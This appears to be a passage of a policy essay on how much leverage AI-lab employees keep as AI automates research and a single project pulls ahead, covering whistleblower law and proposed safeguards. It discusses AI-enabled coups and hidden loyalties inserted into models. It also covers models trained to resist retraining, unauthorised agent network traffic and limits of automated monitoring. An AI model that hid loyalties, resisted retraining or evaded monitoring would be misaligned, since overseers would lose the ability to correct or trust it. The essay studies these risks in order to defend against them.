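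On 4 July Groves asked Cherwell what Szilard had said to him in 1943, hoping to find evidence that Szilard had breached secrecy. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Officials later drew up lists that marked the signers of Szilard's petition as "Important" or "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Dannen, who published the names with the petition, thinks officials used the lists to retaliate. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war, because they either could not get security clearance or objected to the work.

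The episode partly supports Hirschman. More staff objected after the rival had gone, but the defeat of Germany had also removed their main reason for building the bomb, so their lack of alternatives may have had little effect. The episode also fits the game, because the petitioners signed the day after the first successful test, when refusing to work could hardly have prevented the bombing. A refusal at Los Alamos in late 1944 would have done the project far more damage, since the scientists there had not yet solved basic problems with the design.

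### How an AI company differs

Wartime secrecy kept many Manhattan Project workers from knowing that they were building a bomb, so they could not object to it. Franck's committee wrote under the threat of the Espionage Act. Even after the fighting stopped, the Army office in charge, the Manhattan District, told Szilard that the limits on releasing information still applied. AI researchers generally know what their company is building, and Jacob Coxon could reach millions of people in a night. A dominant AI project with close ties to the government might resemble the wartime project, particularly if officials classified its research.

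Groves also had military authority, which no chief executive has. At least two of the petition's signers were soldiers, who could not simply resign. A company can dismiss its critics and sue them for breaking a contract, but it can't order them to stay.

The scientists could also expect the war to end. Some of Rotblat's colleagues planned to join the debate after the first test and others after the war, and a number of them did. Franck's committee became the basis of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded in September 1945, and Rotblat spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. AI development has no comparable endpoint. An employee who waits for a calmer time to object may wait indefinitely, and if the project gains enough power in the meantime, objecting may no longer have any effect.

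### How far ahead is the project?

Whether an employee who leaves can reach anyone able to act depends on how large the project's lead is and whether the project still has to obey the law.

| Project's position | Home government | Courts | Newspapers | Foreign states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead of months | Can regulate it | Can enforce the law | Can ask rivals to check a story | Can regulate it or support a rival |
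| A monopoly under working courts and legislatures | Can act, but may be a partner | Can enforce the law | Can publish, but will struggle to check a story | Can restrict its sales or supplies |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Can act only if it controls the project | Can act only if the project obeys | Can publish only if the project allows it | Can't force it to change |

A company that leads by months still has rivals that can use its former staff. It may fear losing staff more than it would if the companies were level, because its researchers know things that competitors have not yet worked out. If three researchers leave a company that is six months ahead and save its nearest competitor two months, the company loses a third of its lead. R may therefore rise as a lead opens up, and fall towards zero only when competitors no longer have the computing power or knowledge to use what former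 staff could tell them. One of Forethought's proposals would keep competitors closer by requiring the leader to sell them models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

If the project has a monopoly but still obeys the law, public institutions can exert some of the pressure that a rival did. Suppose staff whom the project ignores will leave and testify, and there is a one in five chance that a court or regulator then imposes a penalty of 2. The expected penalty is 0.4, which added to an L of 0.7 gives 1.1, so the project gives way even though R is 0. Employees can also testify without resigning, so this leverage doesn't depend on having somewhere better to work.

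But a court can act only if the project may have broken a law, and much of what worries AI staff, such as the pace of development, is legal. Legislators could change the law, though they would need to understand complaints that few independent experts could check. A foreign state might ban the project's products or withhold equipment the project needed. But an employee who gave that state technical secrets could be prosecuted, and Rotblat's dossier shows how readily security officials can suspect people of this when they leave.

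With a decisive strategic advantage, the project could overpower anyone who tried to act on a leaver's warning. A newspaper might still print the story and a judge might rule against the project, but neither could make it comply. An elected government that controlled the project might continue to obey its own courts, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that formal checks would hold once a project had that much power. The people best placed to restrain it would be those whose work it still needed, and they could do so only by staying and refusing to cooperate.

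Staff may not be able to tell when a monopoly is about to become something more powerful. Managers could hide the newest models from most of them, much as Groves hid the bomb from most of his workers. Someone who wants to warn a court or legislature would therefore have to do it while the project still obeyed those institutions, and probably before having proof of how far ahead the project was.

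## What leverage do staff keep when AI does the research?

A developer can stop needing its researchers even while it still has many rivals. Suppose three companies are equally advanced, each would gladly hire the others' staff, and AI systems now do most of the research at all three. Staff who threaten to leave can still get a job at a rival, but their employer would lose much less work if they left.

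### The game with AI researchers

In the baseline example, where L = 0.7 and R = 0.6, the employer gave way. If AI systems can do nearly all of the staff's work, L falls to 0.1 while R stays at 0.6. The employer then gets 0.4 if it ignores an objection and the staff leave, but only 0.1 if it gives way, so it ignores the objection. Staff who foresee this leave at once. Automation hurts their position as much as the loss of every rival did, since L + R is 0.7 in both cases.

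The employer would still prefer to keep the staff, because it gets a payoff of 1.1 if they stay and 0.4 if they leave. A real company could offer them retention bonuses, as OpenAI reportedly did, which could cost less than restoring the cancelled safety testing.

R may fall too. A rival whose own AI systems do its research has less use for a leaver's labour, and those systems may already have discovered what she knows. She may also know less if she supervised AI agents and never worked through the details of a training run herself. If rivals stop hiring people like her, E also falls.

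| Case | What ignored staff would do | Employer's payoff from ignoring them | Employer's payoff from giving way | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research (L = 0.7, R = 0.6, E = 0.3) | Leave | 0.4 | 0.7 | Object and win |
| AI does most of it, but rivals want what staff know (L = 0.1, R = 0.6, E = 0.3) | Leave | 0.4 | 0.1 | Leave at once |
| AI does most of it everywhere, and rivals have stopped hiring (L = 0.1, R = 0.1, E = −0.2) | Stay | 1.1 | 0.1 | Stay silent |

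Staff who know how the automation works probably haven't lost leverage yet. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A researcher who knows what was removed could take that knowledge to a competitor.

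### Why rulers have always needed other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, make a similar argument about whole countries. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, for example, the US attorney general resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and the deputy attorney general also refused. The next official in line did dismiss the prosecutor, but the refusals made the order notorious.

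In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson also cites Ghana, where officers took power in a coup. They had the weapons but couldn't make the country work without everyone else, and so much of society was dissatisfied with how they ran it that they handed power back to a more democratic government.

Advanced AI could remove people's power to check a leader by letting him replace them with systems that are "singularly loyal" to him. Davidson and colleagues use the phrase for systems that obey one person or a small group, whereas a loyal member in Hirschman's sense may argue with the leadership for years. Strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could later discard even the people who had helped him.

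In one scenario, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, including one to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to someone. The engineers use voice shortly before they lose the leverage behind it.

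A project that needs fewer workers also has fewer potential whistleblowers. Davidson and colleagues worry that a chief executive could have AI systems insert a hidden loyalty without any employee knowing. At Anthropic, human reviewers may see little of the work AI agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's own figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases went to people. Employees also supervise agents on their own projects and would notice some problems that way, but nobody could read everything the agents do.

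The coup argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. The systems would have to outperform top human experts, for a given amount of computing power, in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. It also depends on robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers, and some of the dangers arise only if governments and armies adopt these systems. Davidson and colleagues don't think AI would obey leaders without question by default, and they expect pressure to make it follow the law. They think the danger is greater with a single leading project but would still be serious with several.

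An AI company could stop needing its researchers with much less than this, because it has no army to replace. It would also gain much less, since it could ignore its own staff but would still have to obey the courts and keep its customers.

### How much of the research AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

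In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader index of how much research AI performs. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

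Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. So a person still sets the task and supervises, even where Claude leads.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. People still set priorities,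 judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a model.

METR's November report is the best outside evidence of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that estimate very uncertain. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

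Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. This matters for staff too, since a company might need far fewer researchers well before it needs none.

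All these figures come from companies that choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such releases as patchy and says the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. METR had unusual access, but readers can't check most of what it saw.

### Why the share of code is a poor guide

Staff leverage depends on what a company would lose if people left, whereas the share of code measures only who wrote the lines. People's share can also fall steeply without an equally steep fall in how much they write. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. People wrote only part of that remainder, which also includes automatically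 generated code and some of Claude's work that Anthropic failed to attribute.

Staff also keep leverage if the company needs them to decide what the code is for. One Anthropic employee said they had written no code themselves for about five months, but losing them might hurt the company as much as ever. If Claude wrote 99% of the code but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running, a walkout by the people who choose experiments would still do enormous damage.

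### Who would be hardest to replace?

The remaining experts could even gain leverage for several years before abruptly losing it. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of skilled work, and AI takes over 90 of them and finishes its part almost instantly. A researcher who used to complete one project in 100 hours can now complete ten, so if she stops working, the company loses ten projects instead of one. Once AI takes over the last ten hours as well, the company no longer loses any projects if she stops.

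This follows from Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit its overall pace. Anthropic says it has already reached one such limit, because people can't review code as fast as the company now produces it.

The gain in leverage could be smaller than the example suggests. If the company has only enough computing power for three projects, it loses three when she stops, and it can move some of its displaced engineers into her role. It may also move computing power to other models. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted enough computing power to other models to offset about 85% of the drop. Staff who refused to work on one model might similarly delay it while leaving few chips idle.

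People who set research direction look hard to replace for now. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at various moments in research sessions, and an AI judge that could see how each session turned out compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In another 129 moments, selected because the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, it preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for its best model the previous November.

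The people who run the computing systems may lose their leverage sooner. OpenAI's researchers report that agents are very good at fixing problems with internal infrastructure, and one team there stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. At Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take two to three days. Data centres will need technicians for longer because software can't replace a broken chip, but far more people can do that job than can design a training run.

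People who approve releases matter more for their authority than their skill, so a company could keep them in this role long after AI had become better at judging the evidence. But it could also replace them with someone more agreeable, unless a rule outside its control prevented this. Many of the people who decide what to build and when to release it are also senior managers, so as AI takes over more of the research, leverage may shift from ordinary staff to the executives they would want to restrain.

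### Could AI systems refuse instead?

AI systems that replace staff might take over their role of refusing improper orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to follow the law, and to make research systems refuse to help anyone evade security or insert hidden loyalties. If a chief executive then asked for a secretly loyal model, thousands of copies of the system would refuse. However, copies tend to behave alike, so an argument or false story that persuaded one might well persuade the rest, whereas a human workforce is harder to deceive all at once.

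Developers would also struggle to specify which orders a system should refuse. Laws, instructions and ethical norms conflict, and an AI system may lack the context to tell whether an order is illegal. Most decisions that staff at AI companies have objected to were probably lawful. If a manager shortened a safety test to release a model sooner, a system trained only to obey the law would usually help. AI refusal could therefore block a coup and still do little in the ordinary disputes where staff now use their leverage.

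Developers can retrain an AI system that refuses, or restore an earlier copy that complied, but they can't reset an engineer's opinions this way. An AI system also can't threaten to resign and join a competitor, and the public learns of its objection only if someone passes it on.

How much this objection matters depends on who does the retraining. While people still do it, an engineer whose boss told her to remove a model's refusal to insert hidden loyalties would have good reason to ask why, and could also refuse. Once AI systems do the retraining, a chief executive may need only their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues think that other models might detect and oppose a first attempt, but that secretly loyal systems would help create more once they were in place throughout the company. They also propose security strong enough to stop senior executives from using a model without its safeguards.

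Developers could instead train models to resist retraining, but this would be dangerous because nobody could easily correct a model that had learned the wrong goals. It is probably safer for people to protect AI's ability to refuse through safeguards outside the model, which means setting them up while executives still need their staff.

### When does the leverage run out?

In the game, staff have the most leverage before automation is complete. Their leverage might peak shortly before then, if everything else depends on the last few experts. But it could weaken much earlier if their employer expects to replace them soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after METR's report. Suppose L = 0.7 represents four years of work, spread evenly. An employer that expects to replace its staff after 16 months would lose only a third of that, or about 0.23. Adding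 an R of 0.6 gives 0.83, so the employer would ignore its staff even though it couldn't do its research without them today.

But losing researchers now could delay the automated researcher. If a six-month delay would let a competitor build one first, L could be higher than 0.7. The employer might also expect automation too early and ignore staff it still needs.

Published forecasts don't settle when a company could safely ignore its researchers, and the three sources cited here weren't trying to estimate that. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts AI that can improve itself without people less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to continued progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. McCandlish noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make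 the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Nobody has measured when developers will stop needing staff to choose experiments. A developer could get a rough idea by recording how much its research slows when those staff are away for a month. This might understate how much it needs them, because agents could spend part of the month on work those staff had already planned. The developer would have a strong reason to keep the result secret, because staff could use it to judge how much they could still demand.

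## Can staff leverage be secured before one project dominates?

Staff lose leverage as AI takes over their work and as their company's rivals fall behind. Legal and contractual rights could replace some of that leverage, because an employee with a right to object can use it even if they are easy to replace. But someone has to be able to punish a company that violates these rights, and a dominant project might be able to ignore whoever enforces them.

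### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known list of such rights dates from June 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with benefits a person has already earned, such as vested shares.
2. Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
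3. The company will support open criticism, including in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories agreed that staff should first use an anonymous channel if the company has an adequate one. Until it does, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public.

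Thirteen people signed the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to cancel vested shares, so these four presumably feared some other kind of retaliation.

One objection is that staff could leak dangerous information. William Saunders, who signed the letter, answers part of it in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He separates trade secrets, which another organisation could use to copy a system, from other confidential information such as internal discussions. An employee could then reveal that managers had cut a test short while keeping the company's training methods secret. But some information is dangerous even though no competitor would want it, such as a description of a gap in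 a company's monitoring that could help someone steal a model. An employee with a concern like that needs someone they can safely tell in private.

### Which disclosures does the law protect?

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert review that Newsom had commissioned earlier.

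SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. According to CalMatters' summary, the employee can report a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for catastrophe as 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

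An employee can report a concern to California's attorney general, federal authorities or the company's own compliance officers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that these developers must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and send officers and directors quarterly summaries. An employee who wins a lawsuit over a violation of these protections can recover legal fees.

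These limits would exclude many of the people who have spoken out so far. Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, so he probably would not have counted as a covered employee, and he posted his warning on X. Tomek Korbak worked on safety, but he spoke to METR, which is not among the recipients listed in the Act. He might have a claim over his internal warnings about monitoring, but a weaker one over what he told METR. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

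The same analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company might fear the bad publicity much more than the fine.

EU law covers more people. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as staff, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. People can report to their employer or go straight to a public authority. They can also go to the press if nobody acts in time or the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for some other reason. But the directive only protects reports of breaches of EU law, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a dangerous decision that breaks no rule. It probably also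 gives little protection to an engineer in San Francisco.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Those who faced retaliation could win back their job and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups support the bill. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

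The bill would fill the gap the Right to Warn signatories complained about, since it covers a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if nobody has broken a law. If a developer kept running agents it could no longer monitor, an engineer in Texas could report this under the bill, whether or not safety was part of her job.

But she might struggle to show that the danger was specific. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that experts disagree widely about how likely AI disasters are and when they might happen. The paper cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would protect more honest warnings but also more mistaken ones.

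### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happens to people who report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports. Where they lacked information, they gave a range, so a retaliation rate of "57–67%" means that 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have.

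| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Reported while still employed there | At least 77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Many people on the two lists first complained inside their organisation and went elsewhere later. This suggests that internal channels often fail, though less often than these cases would indicate. If a manager had quietly fixed the problem after the first complaint, the employee would probably not have become famous enough to appear on either list.

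The study can't show which features of a case predict success, because every whistleblower in it succeeded. For example, at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, but the same may be true of whistleblowers who failed. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and add that famous cases are unlikely to be typical. The sample of 30 includes only four who sought anonymity, probably because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become well known.

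Most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees. The wrongdoing was usually continuous, and when it had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. An AI company can train and release several models in that time, so a process that took as long would be of little use to its staff.

### An outside office for warnings

Beri and Baker want the government to set up a whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. Staff could report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website, and get advice on whether they had enough evidence. This would strengthen voice, since people could report without leaving or identifying themselves to their employer.

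Beri and Baker also recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC pays 10–30%, and they suggest more for AI staff, who may be giving up lucrative careers. But 30% of California's maximum penalty would be only $300,000, and some researchers have millions in unvested shares. Rewards would make much difference only if the penalties were far larger.

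The office would receive many false alarms. The commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Those awards mostly relate to tips from earlier years, so the figures don't give a success rate, but the commission clearly has to read many unhelpful reports. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if the office rarely punishes anyone because of them. This is convincing for fraud, which investigators can take years to prove. But if the warning is about a model due for release next week, the office would have to act before it could check the warning or risk acting too late.

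At least a third of the whistleblowers in the study seemed to have a grudge. Someone with a grudge may still be right, so the office should judge the evidence rather than the person's motives. A screenshot showing that a manager cancelled a test is just as informative if the employee who took it was angry about a missed promotion.

### Evaluators who can stop something

Evaluators inside a company could notice problems that employees have missed. Engineers at OpenAI saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company recognised how serious it was only after an audit in July. A reporting channel could not have helped until somebody understood what the traffic meant.

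Evaluators can also pass on what staff are afraid to tell managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) notes that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. But employees may also censor themselves, especially if they think the company will learn who spoke. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, who dealt with METR, could make this self-censorship worse.

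Reviewers can leak secrets too. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. A company can reduce this risk by recording which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

The proposed reviews would check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A reviewer examining Anthropic just after it dropped its promise to pause could have found that it was following its new policy perfectly, even if half the staff thought the change was a mistake.

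Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, object that the evaluators the companies promised in September could look and warn but not stop anything. They compare them with bank supervisors, who don't depend on the bank for their pay and can move from a question to a warning to an order. They propose paying evaluators from a fund shared by all the AI companies and letting them block a short list of actions:

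- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions like these, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea. Their point about pay and dismissal is still a good one, because an evaluator whose contract the company can cancel is in much the same position as an employee.

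Their plan would begin with a contract, which they admit "binds least when it matters most". A company ordered to stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They cite the New York banks that, before the United States had a central bank, examined each other and expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the other members, but a dominant AI project would not need its former rivals. A contract among companies would therefore lose much of its force once one had pulled far ahead.

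### Shares that survive a resignation

The first Right to Warn principle would reduce the financial loss from quitting by protecting employees' vested shares. A company could go further and let employees keep some unvested shares if they resign over safety. Courts could enforce this as part of the employment contract.

Protecting the shares of staff who leave would do little to make a dominant project listen. In the game described earlier, it would raise E, but without a rival to join, staff would also need L to be above 1. Otherwise those who would have stayed silent would simply leave. The protection would mainly help those who wanted to resign publicly but could not afford to.

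It would also give staff a financial reason to find a safety objection. Someone with $3 million in unvested shares and a new job offer might sincerely come to believe that their current employer was reckless. The contract could require a specific event, such as a release that broke the company's own framework, and let an outside arbitrator decide whether it had happened.

Shares also give former employees a financial stake in the company. If a public warning lowered the company's value by 5%, a former employee with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000. Companies could avoid this by offering to buy the shares at a fixed price when someone resigns.

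### A vote for staff, or a way to stop

A company could give staff a seat on the committee that approves releases. This would give them a voice that didn't depend on how easily the company could replace them. Large German companies must include employee representatives on their supervisory boards.

But an elected representative would answer to the majority of staff, most of whom build products and own shares. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded the return of their dismissed chief executive. A vote might therefore weaken the small group of people who want a delay.

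Hastings-Woodhouse considers a case in which the US government runs all AGI development as one project. She proposes letting any member of the technical staff, however junior, stop a training run by telling a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. The person would have to justify the pause to the project's safety monitors within about an hour, and to the board and a senior official within several more hours. Only the board could extend the pause for long. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

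A power that only lets staff stop a training run is harder to misuse than a vote. Researchers who wanted to keep training could not use it to prevent a pause, as they might by threatening to leave. Staff would still sometimes stop runs by mistake. If each of 1,000 technical staff wrongly stopped a run for an hour once every ten years, the project would lose about 100 hours a year, or just over 1% of its time. That loss seems reasonable if even one of the pauses prevents a disaster.

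A spy or saboteur could also stop runs. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage. Under her more cautious alternative, staff could only request a pause, and monitors would quickly review the request. This could be too slow if a dangerous model were improving within hours, though nobody knows whether that is possible.

For slower decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company record each objection before it decides, and that anyone who overrules one sign a written reason. Only the outside supervisor would see the names of those who objected. This would not let staff block a release, but it would keep managers from claiming later that nobody had warned them.

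### Separate risk monitors in a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a centralised project to separate the people who estimate risk from those who decide what to do about it. Somebody who wants to release a model has a motive to believe that the risk is low. Under her proposal, a risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step, such as starting to train a model or using it inside the project. A board of technical experts would then have to approve the step by more than a simple majority.

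Separating these jobs might lead staff to share less information. For that reason, the US National Research Council recommended in 1983 keeping risk assessment distinct from risk management, but not giving them to entirely separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks weekly meetings would prevent this problem.

The team would be a form of voice built into the organisation, and it could end up like George Ball, whose colleagues heard him out on Vietnam and then ignored him. The board's vote offers some protection, because the project could not continue until the board agreed. But nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. If one expert says 1% and another 50%, the team's figure will depend heavily on whom the project hired.

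Staff outside the team would have their own channel for dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse models this on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a three-person panel reviews a technical objection, ideally without anyone from the objector's chain of command. A colleague can present the case to keep the objector anonymous, and the objector can appeal. Existing law protects government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it is unclear whether it would protect someone who used this channel.

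### Who could still enforce these rights?

Each proposal depends on someone outside the project, whose power may change if the project loses its last rival or merges with the state.

| Proposal | Exit or voice | Who could enforce it against a project with no rival | Who could enforce it if the project had merged with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reporting office | Voice | Regulators and courts | Courts, or an office that answers to the legislature |
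| Evaluators inside the company | Voice | Regulators, if a law gives evaluators the power to stop work | Evaluators whom the legislature appoints and pays |
| Shares that survive resignation | Exit | Courts, under the employment contract | Courts, unless the government has replaced the shares with salaries |
| Staff vote or power to stop work | Voice | Courts, if a law or the company's charter grants it | The legislature and courts, if a law grants it |
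| Separate risk-monitoring team | Voice | A regulator, if the law requires a team | A board with legal powers from Congress |

All these enforcers need the project to obey the law, so none could do much against a decisive strategic advantage.

A merger with the state would cause problems sooner. California's attorney general might have no power over a federal project, which could claim that state law doesn't apply to it. A federal whistleblower office might report to the same president who had ordered the project to hurry. Congress would be a better place to take a complaint if some members were cleared to hear secret information. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the project's board its powers by law, so that the project's leaders couldn't simply overrule it. The president could still appoint a more compliant board, although she suggests borrowing rules that require Senate approval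 and cap the number of members from one party.

A dominant project could also lobby to repeal the laws that restrain it, and it could drop its own promises even more easily. Companies already try to shape such laws, as Anthropic did when it circulated a draft federal law in 2026.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that customers, insurers and cloud providers make outside supervision a condition of doing business with an AI company. The company would then have more to lose by breaking the promise, but only while it still needed these partners. A dominant project with its own data centres could do without a cloud provider.

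Another safeguard would be a long delay before any repeal took effect. If a company had to give six months' public notice before weakening its protections, staff could object or leave under the old terms. Outsiders would also learn that the company no longer wanted to be bound, perhaps while a court or a competitor could still respond.
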